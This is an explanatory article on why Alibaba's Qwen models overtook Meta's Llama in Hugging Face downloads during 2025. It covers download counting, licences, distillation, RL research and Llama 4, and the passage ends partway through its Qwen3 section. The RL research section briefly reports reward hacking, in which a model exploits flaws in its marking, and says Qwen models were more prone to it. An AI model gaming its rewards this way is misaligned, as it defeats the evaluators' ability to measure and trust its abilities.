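# How Alibaba's Qwen passed Meta's Llama in Hugging Face downloads in 2025

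## Open-weight models and how Hugging Face counts downloads

In late summer 2025, Alibaba's Qwen language models passed Meta's Llama models in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing AI models. Alibaba, a Chinese company, and Meta, a US company, both give these models away, so downloads are one way to compare them. The figures come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 language models and publishes the download series known as the ATOM data.

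A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training. People in the field use "weights" to mean more or less the same thing. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size, so "8B" in a model's name means eight billion parameters.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The developer of a closed model instead keeps the weights on its own servers and offers access through an app or a programming interface. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief on Chinese models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), uses "open" for models whose weights are free to download, use and modify. Users can adapt these models to their own purposes and keep their data in-house. Once the files are on someone else's machine, neither Meta nor Alibaba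 can see how much the model is used there, and *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that no central source has complete data on this use.

"Open-source" is a stronger claim than "open-weight". A programmer can rebuild ordinary software from its source code, but someone with only a model's weights cannot repeat the training or check what the model learned from without the training data and code. Many people therefore reserve "open-source AI" for releases that include both, which Meinhardt and colleagues note are uncommon. News reports often call Llama and Qwen open-source, but open-weight is the accurate term. Lambert and Brand also prefer it, because they count any set of weights on Hugging Face, whatever its licence and whatever else the developer published.

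### Sizes, families and derivatives

A model's size determines who can run it. In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, a model with 0.5 billion parameters (0.5B) takes up about one gigabyte and runs on a laptop. A 70B model takes up about 140 gigabytes and usually needs a server with several AI chips.

Those figures are for the files, but the amount of computation also depends on the model's design. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (about 5.5%) per token. This saves computation but not storage, because the next token may need any of the experts, so the machine must hold them all. Model names often give both the total and active parameter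 counts, as in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters in total and uses about 3 billion per token. The ATOM data classify mixture-of-experts models by total parameters, so DeepSeek-R1 is in the largest size class even though it does less arithmetic per token than a dense 70B model.

A model family is everything a developer releases under one name, across sizes and versions. Lambert and Brand count 66 models in Qwen3, which is a single generation of Qwen. "Qwen's downloads" is thus the sum of many models' separate download counts, and a few models can account for most of it. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the site's 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each.

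Many of the models on Hugging Face are derivatives, meaning that someone made them from another model, called the base model. (Researchers also use "base model" for a model that has had its initial training but has not yet learned to follow instructions.) The most familiar way to make a derivative is fine-tuning, or training the model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. An adapter adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A merge combines the weights of several models, and a quantization stores the same weights at lower precision so that they fit on cheaper hardware. A filter that the site added in May 2026 counts all four as non-base models, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog*.

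Whoever uploads a derivative can name its parent model in a tag. Lambert and Brand use these tags to work out which model families people build on, leaving out derivatives with five downloads or fewer and copies merely repackaged for home computers. Each model page has its own download counter, so downloads of a fine-tuned Qwen that someone else uploaded don't add to Alibaba's count.

### What happens when a program loads a model

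Hugging Face hosts models on the Hugging Face Hub. The Hub has been the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an anonymous journal submission. Each model has a repository, a folder of files with a name such as "Qwen/Qwen2-7B". A person can click on a file to save it, but most of the relevant traffic comes from programs.

vLLM's *Integration with Hugging Face* describes the process for vLLM, a popular program for running language models on servers, and happens to use a Qwen model as its example. The operator types a command with the repository's name. vLLM looks for a file called config.json, a short list of settings that describes how the model is built. If the operator gave a folder on the local disk, vLLM reads the file from there. Otherwise it tries the cache, a local store of files from earlier downloads, and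 if the cache has no copy, it fetches one from the Hub. From the settings vLLM learns which architecture the model has and picks the matching code. Then it loads the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and finally the weights, which are nearly all of the data. Transformers, Hugging Face's own library, does much the same job with a single command, from_pretrained, which Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes as downloading and loading a model's weights and configuration.

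Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the Hub measures a model's downloads by counting only requests for certain "query files", which usually don't include the weights. A large model's weights are split across many files, so counting every file would record thirty downloads for each copy of a model stored in thirty pieces. By default, the query file is config.json or one of three less common equivalents. Every request for it adds to the count, whether it is a GET request, which asks for the file itself, or a HEAD request, which asks only for details such as the file's size and version.

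A "download" on Hugging Face is usually a request for a small settings file, which may or may not be followed by a download of the gigabytes of weights. An example in Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* lists the config.json of t5-small, an older Google model, at 1,197 bytes.

Some software libraries are exceptions and use other query files. For NeMo, every download of a file ending in .nemo counts. The largest exception is GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers. A GGUF file contains everything the model needs, so the Hub counts each one downloaded. A repository may offer the same model at many levels of precision, so copying the whole repository can register many downloads at once, though Hugging Face notes that most users download a single file.

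Lambert and Brand define a download more loosely, as any web request to a model's files. Hugging Face's narrower definition should take precedence because the ATOM data come from Hugging Face's own counters. The Interconnects post *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from the newsletter behind the ATOM data, repeats the looser definition and calls downloads "a very noisy metric", though still the best one available.

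Most of the noise in download counts comes from programs reloading models they have already downloaded. Hugging Face's *Environment variables* explains that even when the newest version of a file is in the local cache, the download tool still contacts the Hub to check for a newer one. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* shows that this check is a HEAD request. If the file has not changed, the tool uses the local copy. But Hugging Face counts a HEAD request for config.json as a download, so reloading a model usually adds to its count.

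Hugging Face's download counts have puzzled people for years. In the forum thread *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak described a private model that showed about 11 downloads although its owner had only looked at its web page. The reply was that Hugging Face's hosted service loaded the model in the background to offer a demonstration, and that each load raised the counter.

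Nor does the Hub merge repeat requests from the same person. It does so for datasets: Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* sets out a rule by which everything that one internet address fetches from a dataset within five minutes is a single download. The page on models has no such rule, and Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* states outright that download figures "are not deduplicated by user." Organisations on the most expensive plan can buy anonymised logs of requests for their own models and work out unique downloaders from those. Outsiders see only the total. (Deduplicated counts of Qwen and Llama do exist, and they are a separate measure.)

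### A test server and a company

A hypothetical software firm has a test server that loads a 0.5B model 100 times a day to check that its code still works, and nobody reads the model's output. The server downloads the weights on the first morning and caches them. Each later load sends one HEAD request for config.json. At one counted request per load, that makes 3,000 downloads in thirty days.

Another company downloads a 70B model once, copies it to its own machines, and uses it to serve 5,000 customers over the same thirty days. Hugging Face counts this as one download, so the first model appears 3,000 times as popular as the second.

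Small technical choices can greatly change these counts. If the software firm sets the download tool to offline mode, the tool sends no requests and the 3,000 downloads shrink to about one. The same happens if the firm requests an exact version of the model by its identifier, because the tool finds that version in the cache and does not contact the Hub. The second company's count would rise, even with the same number of customers, if it rented new cloud machines with empty caches every morning and each one downloaded the model again.

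The numbers here are made up, but the distortion does occur. Lambert and Brand write that automated tests, bots and repeated downloads inflate the totals, particularly for small models, and that a large deployment can appear as a single download. Tests often use small models because they load quickly and because one small model can stand in for every larger model with the same architecture.

Hugging Face applies the same counting rule to both families, so the noise would largely cancel out if Qwen and Llama had the same range of sizes and similar users. But Qwen has models with 0.5B and 0.6B parameters, while the smallest Llama has about 1B, so test traffic could favour Qwen. The totals alone don't show how much of Qwen's count came from such traffic.

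### Monthly and cumulative counts

Hugging Face publishes two download figures for each model, and people mix them up. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, "downloads" covers the last 30 days and "downloads_all_time" covers everything since the model's creation. A program that requests a list of models normally gets only the 30-day figure. In the forum thread *Model download statistics*, a researcher collecting daily data in 2025 asked how the total for an OpenAI speech model could have fallen overnight. The answer was that the figure covered only the last 30 days. It falls whenever the day leaving that window had more downloads than the day entering it.

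The claim that Qwen passed Llama refers to cumulative downloads, the total up to a given date. Counting this way gives an advantage to model families that were released earlier. The invented example below shows downloads in millions, with family B getting more downloads in every month of the year.

| Family | Total on 1 January | Downloads each month | Total on 1 July | Total on 1 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
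| A | 300 | 20 | 420 | 500 |
| B | 200 | 30 | 380 | 500 |

On 1 July, A would still lead in total downloads. B starts 100 million behind and gains 10 million a month, so it needs ten months to catch up. The time needed to catch up is always the gap in total downloads divided by the difference in monthly downloads. If that difference is small, a model family can stay in first place for years after most new users have gone elsewhere. Qwen's monthly downloads must therefore have overtaken Llama's some time before its total did in late summer 2025.

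An outsider can calculate a calendar month's downloads by saving the all-time figure at the start and end of the month and subtracting the first from the second. Lambert and Brand have extended their series this way since August 2025. Adding up the 30-day figures from successive days would count most downloads many times, because the windows overlap.

Subtracting all-time figures assumes that they can only rise, but some fell in June 2026. The forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) gives daily readings for three models. Between 8 and 13 June, the all-time figure for Qwen3.5-4B fell from 19,704,972 to 18,001,904, a drop of 1.7 million, or 8.6%, and the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell by 10.4%. A Hugging Face employee replied that this was a known issue and that the team was working on it, but did not give a cause. These readings come some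 nine months after Qwen passed Llama and do not affect that date, but they show that the exact day of the reading matters for 2026 totals.

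## 2023 to March 2025: Llama takes the lead and Qwen2.5 gains ground

The Paris start-up Mistral AI led downloads in the ATOM data before Llama did. In late 2023 it released Mistral 7B, a small dense model, and Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model. Lambert and Brand find that European models had more than half of all downloads at this stage, entirely because of these two. Their data starts in November 2023, so it misses the first months of Llama 2, which Meta had released that July. They say that people in 2023 mostly built on Mistral's models and the first two Llama generations. People kept downloading Mistral 7B, and one version of it had 58.7 million downloads by 23 May 2026, but Mistral's total never grew as Llama's and then Qwen's did.

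### Why developers chose Llama 3

Meta released Llama 3 in 8B and 70B sizes in April 2024, then Llama 3.1, which added a 405B model, in July. US models soon had more than half of all downloads. Lambert and Brand attribute this to Llama 3's permissive licence and range of sizes.

The three sizes suited very different users. The 8B model takes up about 16 gigabytes and the 405B about 810. Willison (2024), a software developer, expected the 8B to run comfortably on consumer hardware. Meta cut the 405B from two bytes per parameter to one so that it would run on a single server, according to its announcement, *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024). Although Meta promoted the 405B as "the first frontier-level open source AI model", most of the downloads went to the 8B. By 23 May 2026 the 8B "Instruct" version, trained to follow instructions, had 152.4 million downloads, against 21.6 million for the 70B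 and 3.9 million for the 405B.

Llama 3.1 was also easy to use. It could handle 128,000 tokens at once, and Meta had trained it to use tools by writing requests that another program, such as a search engine, carries out. Meta had worked with the developers of vLLM and PyTorch, a widely used AI library, so that both supported the new models from the first day. More than 25 companies, including Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, offered services for the models at launch. A developer could therefore try Llama 3.1 on a laptop, rent it from a cloud provider or run it on a company server, with much the same code.

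### What the Llama licence requires

"Permissive" needs some qualification. The licence lets people use, modify and redistribute Llama without paying, but it is Meta's own contract and has conditions that standard open-source licences lack. The main ones in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) are:

- Anyone who distributes Llama, or a product containing it, must include a copy of the licence and prominently display "Built with Llama".
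- Anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to train or improve a model, and then distributes that model, must start the model's name with "Llama".
- All users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy.
- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse.

A user who sues Meta, claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property, loses the licence.

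The 700-million-user threshold dates from Llama 2, and Meta kept it in Llama 3.1. Fortune (2023) described it as a way to lock out rivals and mentioned ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The threshold applies only at the release date, so a company that grows past it later keeps its rights to that version. Very few companies are near that size, so the rules that mattered to most developers were those on naming and display.

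*Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows that the Llama 3 licence had prohibited using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Llama 3.1 removed this restriction in July 2024. Developers could then use the 405B model to write training examples for a smaller model, even one from another company, provided that the resulting model's name began with "Llama".

Meta also gated Llama on Hugging Face. Anyone can read a gated model's page, but to download the files, a user has to log in, share some personal details, accept the licence and wait for approval. After that, any program that downloads the model must send an access token, a kind of password tied to the user's account. Alibaba left its Qwen2.5 repositories open, so a test server could load those models without an account.

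This difference probably raised Qwen's count relative to Llama's, because much of the traffic comes from automated programs, but nobody has measured by how much. Some people also avoided the gate by downloading copies of Llama that others had uploaded, which did not count towards Meta's total.

### Qwen2.5

Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024. Lambert and Brand call it a pivotal moment, mainly because so many people then began building derivatives of Qwen. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists seven sizes: 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B. Each came as a base model and an Instruct version. Including quantized versions, the release had more than 100 models.

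Llama 3.1 had no models smaller than 8B or between 8B and 70B. Later that month, Meta released Llama 3.2, which included 1B and 3B models. Alibaba had brought back the 3B, 14B and 32B sizes, which its previous generation lacked. It considered them cost-effective for people with limited hardware and thought other open-weight developers offered too few models in those sizes. The 32B model takes up about 64 gigabytes, less than half as much as Llama 3.1 70B, and outscored it on general knowledge and mathematics in Alibaba's tests.

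Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, compared with 7 trillion for Qwen2 and over 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B. It used Qwen2 models to score the quality of the text and sort it by subject, then cut back on e-commerce, social media and entertainment in favour of science and technology. Qwen2 models also generated some of the new training text, particularly in mathematics and programming. Alibaba then trained Qwen2.5 on more than a million examples of good answers and about 150,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

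The family also included specialised models, Qwen2.5-Coder for programming and Qwen2.5-Math for mathematics, and Alibaba used the training data for both in the general models too. The Qwen2.5-VL models, which accept images, followed in early 2025.

The table gives some of the scores that the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists for the Instruct versions. Higher is better.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
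|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 56.3 | 48.3 | 71.1 | 66.4 | 73.3 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 36.4 | 32.8 | 49.0 | 46.7 | 51.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 75.5 | 51.9 | 83.1 | 68.0 | 73.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 84.8 | 72.6 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 89.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 28.7 | 8.3 | 55.5 | 32.1 | 41.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 71.2 | 75.9 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 86.0 |
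| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 52.0 | 27.8 | 81.2 | 55.7 | 69.3 |

Qwen2.5 72B beat Llama 3.1 70B on all 13 benchmarks that Alibaba reported, and the 7B model beat Llama 3.1 8B on all but IFEval. The 72B model won seven and lost six against Llama 3.1 405B, which is more than five times its size. The gaps between models of similar size are widest on Arena-Hard, MATH and LiveCodeBench. Even Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 55.2 on MATH, higher than Llama 3.1 8B.

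Alibaba reported these scores for its own models, and the mathematics results in particular need some caution. Alibaba removed training text that had at least 13 tokens in common with a test question if those tokens made up at least 60% of the shorter of the two texts. A reworded question could pass that filter, and later studies found signs that MATH problems had got through.

Alibaba released five of the seven sizes under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no user threshold or naming rule. The 3B model had a research licence, and the 72B had Alibaba's own Qwen licence. This gave Alibaba more control over its best open-weight model than over the small ones. The research licence doesn't seem to have deterred many people. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had 89.4 million downloads by 23 May 2026, more than either Llama 3.2 model of similar size.

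### DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models

Qwen's next boost came from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. At 671B parameters it was far too large for most people to run, so DeepSeek also released six smaller models that imitate it, four made from Qwen2.5 and two from Llama.

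The technique is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company did it:

1. DeepSeek collected a large set of questions, mostly in mathematics and programming. A partly trained version of R1 wrote several answers to each, including the working.
2. DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. Where a simple rule could check the result, a program did so. In other cases DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, compared the answer with a reference solution. DeepSeek also discarded working that mixed languages or was hard to read, which left about 600,000 examples.
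3. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions.
4. It fine-tuned each student on the whole set, going through it two or three times. The student learned to predict the next token of each worked answer, just as it had earlier learned to predict ordinary text.

The student needs only the teacher's text, not its parameters. The full set held about 4.3 billion tokens, which is tiny compared with the 18 trillion that Qwen2.5 had already been trained on. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the students, although it expected that doing so would improve them further.

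| Distilled model | Made from | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 |

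AIME is a US mathematics competition for school students. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading closed model that did not reason at length in this way, scored 9.3% on it. The 1.5B model, which is small enough to run on a phone, scored about three times as high. The 32B Qwen student also scored slightly higher than a Llama student more than twice its size in mathematics, though not in science. The 7B and 8B rows are not quite a fair comparison of the two families, because the 7B Qwen student started from a version specialised in mathematics.

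DeepSeek also gave Qwen2.5-32B more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without any of R1's answers. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, while the version distilled from R1 scored 72.6%. The lesson for anyone with a modest budget was to train a good small model on a stronger model's reasoning, and Qwen2.5 came in more sizes for this than Llama did.

The distilled models did not add directly to Qwen's download count, because they are in DeepSeek's repositories. By 23 May 2026 the 32B Qwen student had 24.7 million downloads, according to Lambert and Brand, about as many as R1 itself and more than the 22.2 million for Alibaba's own Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The Llama 70B student had 4.6 million. Qwen did gain exposure, because the most talked-about release of early 2025 had "Qwen" in the names of four of its models. The Llama students have "Llama" near the end of their names, although Meta's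 licence asks for it at the start. The distilled models also stayed in use for research. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports experiments on all four Qwen students and the larger Llama one.

### Qwen in reinforcement-learning research

R1 also prompted a lot of academic work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards the model for correct ones. Researchers usually tested the method on small Qwen2.5 models.

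R1's training used the GRPO algorithm, which compares a model's answers to the same question with one another. Each answer's score, or advantage, is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, and the 4 right ones each get a reward of 1 while the other 12 get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely. If all 16 are wrong, every answer scores zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question.

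The starting model therefore has to be able to solve some of the problems already, and it has to be small, because a laboratory may need to generate millions of long answers. A 7B model that is unusually good at mathematics meets both needs, and the Apache licence left researchers free to publish what they made. DeepSeek's results also suggest that the choice of starting model matters. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that reinforcement learning failed to improve an unnamed 7B model on AIME but raised Qwen2-Math-7B, from the generation before Qwen2.5, to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own Instruct version.

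In 2025 Shao and colleagues found that these models could improve at math even when trained with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the field, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 29.1 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, when correct answers earned the reward, and by 21.4 points when the rewards were random. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so about three quarters of the apparent learning could happen without that information. Llama and the US-built OLMo2 improved little or got worse with random rewards.

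*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with the same set-up and found the same difference between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Part of Qwen's gain was only the model getting used to the chat template wrapped around each test problem. It had not been trained on that template, which lowered its starting score. Random rewards did little to improve the Instruct version.

There are three main explanations for the rest:

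- **Habit.** Qwen2.5-Math often writes computer code as part of its working, and this tends to help. GRPO limits, or "clips", how far one update can change the model, and Shao and colleagues argue that clipping strengthens whatever the model already does most. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B almost never writes code while reasoning, so it has no such habit to strengthen. But the same paper notes that the general Qwen2.5 models improved by moving away from code, which is hard to square with this account.
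- **Contamination.** The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B managed 3.8%. On a fresh set of problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this and proposes that random rewards push the model into recalling stored answers.
- **Strength.** Stronger models may simply benefit more, whichever family they come from. *Checking the Checkers* cites work in which random rewards also helped some models outside the Qwen family, and in which clipping was too weak to explain the effect. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied a model's answers are. It accepts that Qwen2.5-Math may have seen some of MATH, but considers its own training data clean.

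The reconstruction test is the most direct evidence of the three, and a 54.6% success rate is very hard to explain unless the problems were in the training data. The gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen2.5 came out. But contamination doesn't explain the gains in other model families. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

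This casts doubt on Qwen's lead in MATH in particular, since the general Qwen2.5 models shared training data with Qwen2.5-Math, but not on its lead in programming or open-ended requests. It also meant that a method that worked on Qwen might not work on other models. *Checking the Checkers* mentions a similar difference in reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the marking: Llama 3.1 8B resisted it even when primed, unlike Qwen models of similar size. The spurious-reward results gave researchers a reason to test other families as well, but by then Qwen2.5 was already the standard starting point.

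### Llama's largest lead

According to Lambert and Brand, Llama's lead in downloads was largest in the first quarter of 2025. They give totals by region for that period, but not for Llama and Qwen separately. By the end of February 2025, US models had 177 million cumulative downloads, Chinese models 97 million and European models 65 million. The US total includes Google's and Microsoft's models and the Chinese total includes DeepSeek's, so Llama had at most 177 million downloads and Qwen at most 97 million.

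Meta had already announced a much higher number in July 2024, more than 300 million downloads of all Llama versions, but didn't say what it counted. The ATOM data cover only Hugging Face, start in November 2023 and, for this period, leave out suspicious spikes in daily downloads. Meta may have included other websites or other people's derivatives. Its 300 million therefore can't be compared with an ATOM figure for Qwen.

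If Llama's lead in total downloads was largest in the first quarter of 2025, then Qwen's monthly downloads caught up with Llama's at about that time, roughly half a year before its total did.

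## April to July 2025: Llama 4 and Qwen3

Meta and Alibaba each released a new generation of models in April 2025. By then Qwen's monthly downloads had roughly caught up with Llama's, although Llama was still well ahead in total downloads. Meta went first, on 5 April, with two models far too large for the laptops and single graphics cards that could run Llama 3.1 8B.

### Llama 4 Scout and Maverick

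Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced Scout and Maverick, which anyone could download, and previewed a third model, Behemoth. The Llama 4 models were Meta's first to use a mixture-of-experts architecture.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Experts | Hardware, according to Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 109B | 17B | 16 | One H100 chip, with compressed weights |
| Maverick | 400B | 17B | 128 | One server of H100 chips |
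| Behemoth (preview) | Nearly 2,000B | 288B | 16 | Not given |

The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Scout takes up about 218 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one H100 only when reduced to four bits (half a byte) per parameter. That brings it down to about 55 gigabytes, which is still more than the 32 gigabytes on the best consumer graphics cards of the time. Maverick takes up about 400 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, so it needs a server with eight H100s.

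In return, both models were cheap to run at scale. Maverick alternates dense layers with mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a shared expert and only one of 128 others. This suited Meta, whose assistant had almost a billion monthly users. "We build what we want, and then we open-source it," Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Patel in a podcast interview from 29 April. He said Meta had chosen the sizes so that each model would fit on one server and answer quickly, especially in voice features.

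Both models accept images as well as text. Meta trained them on more than 30 trillion tokens in 200 languages, although *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) lists only 12 as officially supported. Scout can take in 10 million tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for Llama 3.1.

The first independent results were decent but not outstanding. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reported scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models. On the firm's general index, Maverick scored 49 and Scout 36, against 53 for DeepSeek's latest V3 model. The firm then began accepting a multiple-choice answer format that it had been marking as wrong, which raised Maverick to 50 and Scout to 43. Maverick came close to DeepSeek-V3 with less than half the active parameters, and it cost less to use.

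The Llama 4 models did poorly when the website Fiction.live tested how well models keep track of events and of what each character knows in long stories. At 120,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 28.1% for Maverick and 15.6% for Scout. That length is about 1% of the 10 million tokens that Meta advertised for Scout. Meta based its figure on tests of finding a hidden passage in a long text and predicting computer code, neither of which requires a model to follow a plot.

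Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed the uneven results to hosting services that had not finished setting up the models. He also denied a rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

### The version on Chatbot Arena

The most damaging dispute was about Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

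Meta announced Maverick with a rating of 1417, which put it in second place on LMArena. Meta also mentioned that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model that people could download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with a lot of emojis. That version fell to fifth when LMArena adjusted for length and formatting. LMArena then tested the released Maverick, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

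LMArena complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had tuned the model to please human voters. heise online headlined its article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, but pointed out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Zuckerberg told Patel that tuning a version of Maverick to reach the top had been "relatively easy", and that the released model had no such tuning. He took this as a reason not to trust leaderboards.

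Meta had also tested an unusual number of models there in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the site, counted 27 unnamed Meta variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025. Google, the next most active, had 10. Including the separate image leaderboard, Meta's total was 43. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score inflates its result. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had random error, the highest would be about two standard errors too high on average.

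Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, went further when he left the company. "Results were fudged a little bit," he told the Financial Times in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, adding that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account is probably second-hand, since he also said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, and the Arena score is the only clearly documented case.

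### Behemoth, "Little Llama" and Meta's change of course

Meta used Behemoth to help train the other two models. Maverick's initial training used Behemoth's predictions as well as ordinary text. In April Meta claimed that Behemoth already beat GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at the time, on several science and mathematics tests.

Reuters' *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports* (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal account that, by mid-May, engineers were struggling to improve the model and staff were questioning whether it was enough of an advance to release. According to Nusca's *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025), Meta had moved the launch to June and then to "fall or later", though it had never promised a date in public. Meta never released Behemoth, which Lockwood's *Llama 4* attributes to poor performance.

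The missing small model mattered more for downloads. In January 2025 Zuckerberg had told investors that "Llama 4 mini" had finished its initial training, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). In April he told Patel that the 8B had been the most popular Llama 3 model, and that a Llama 4 of that size, codenamed "Little Llama", would probably follow within a few months. It did not. ("Llama 4 mini" may have been the same model or an early name for Scout.)

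Meta had a newer 8B model, Llama 3.3 8B. *Everything we announced at our first-ever LlamaCon* (2025), published on the day of the Patel interview, offered it only to selected customers of Meta's online service, who could fine-tune it there. Hugging Face's *Llama 3.3 8B Instruct* page, by an outside developer, describes how the weights became public in December 2025. The developer fine-tuned the model slightly, downloaded the result, subtracted the adapter that Meta had merged into it, and uploaded what remained. In the developer's tests, the model scored 37.0 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 29.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The files contained odd references to the original Llama 3, so the developer was only "pretty sure" what the model was. If the identification is right, Meta had an improved model in its most popular size and chose not to publish it.

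At the same event, Meta announced that Llama had passed one billion downloads. As with its earlier figure of 300 million, Meta didn't say what it counted.

Meta then reorganised its AI work. In June 2025 it bought 49% of the data company Scale AI for more than $14 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead a new team, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*. Wang became Meta's chief AI officer and ran its "TBD Lab", which builds the company's most advanced models. LeCun linked the reorganisation to Llama 4, saying that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the generative AI group.

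Meta's public position on openness changed more slowly. In April Zuckerberg worried that other companies would close their models if Meta stopped releasing its own, and gave Android as an example of a product that had become less open. OODA Loop's *Meta's New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes* describes a July New York Times report that Wang and a few others had discussed dropping Behemoth and developing a closed model. According to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, a spokesperson replied that Meta's position was "unchanged" and that it would keep releasing leading open models, but that it had never released everything.

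At the end of that month, Zuckerberg wrote that the risks of superintelligence meant Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). This did not rule out another open Llama, but none appeared in the rest of 2025. By the end of the year, Meta was working on two models for release in 2026, codenamed Mango and Avocado. Meta's *Llama 4* page still listed no newer Llama in August 2026.

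### Qwen3

Alibaba released Qwen3 at the end of April 2025. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six dense models, with 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B parameters, and two mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, whose names give their total and active parameter counts. Each MoE layer in these two models has 128 experts and sends each token to eight of them.

All eight had the Apache 2.0 licence, including the 235B. With Qwen2.5, Alibaba had kept the 3B and the 72B under more restrictive terms.

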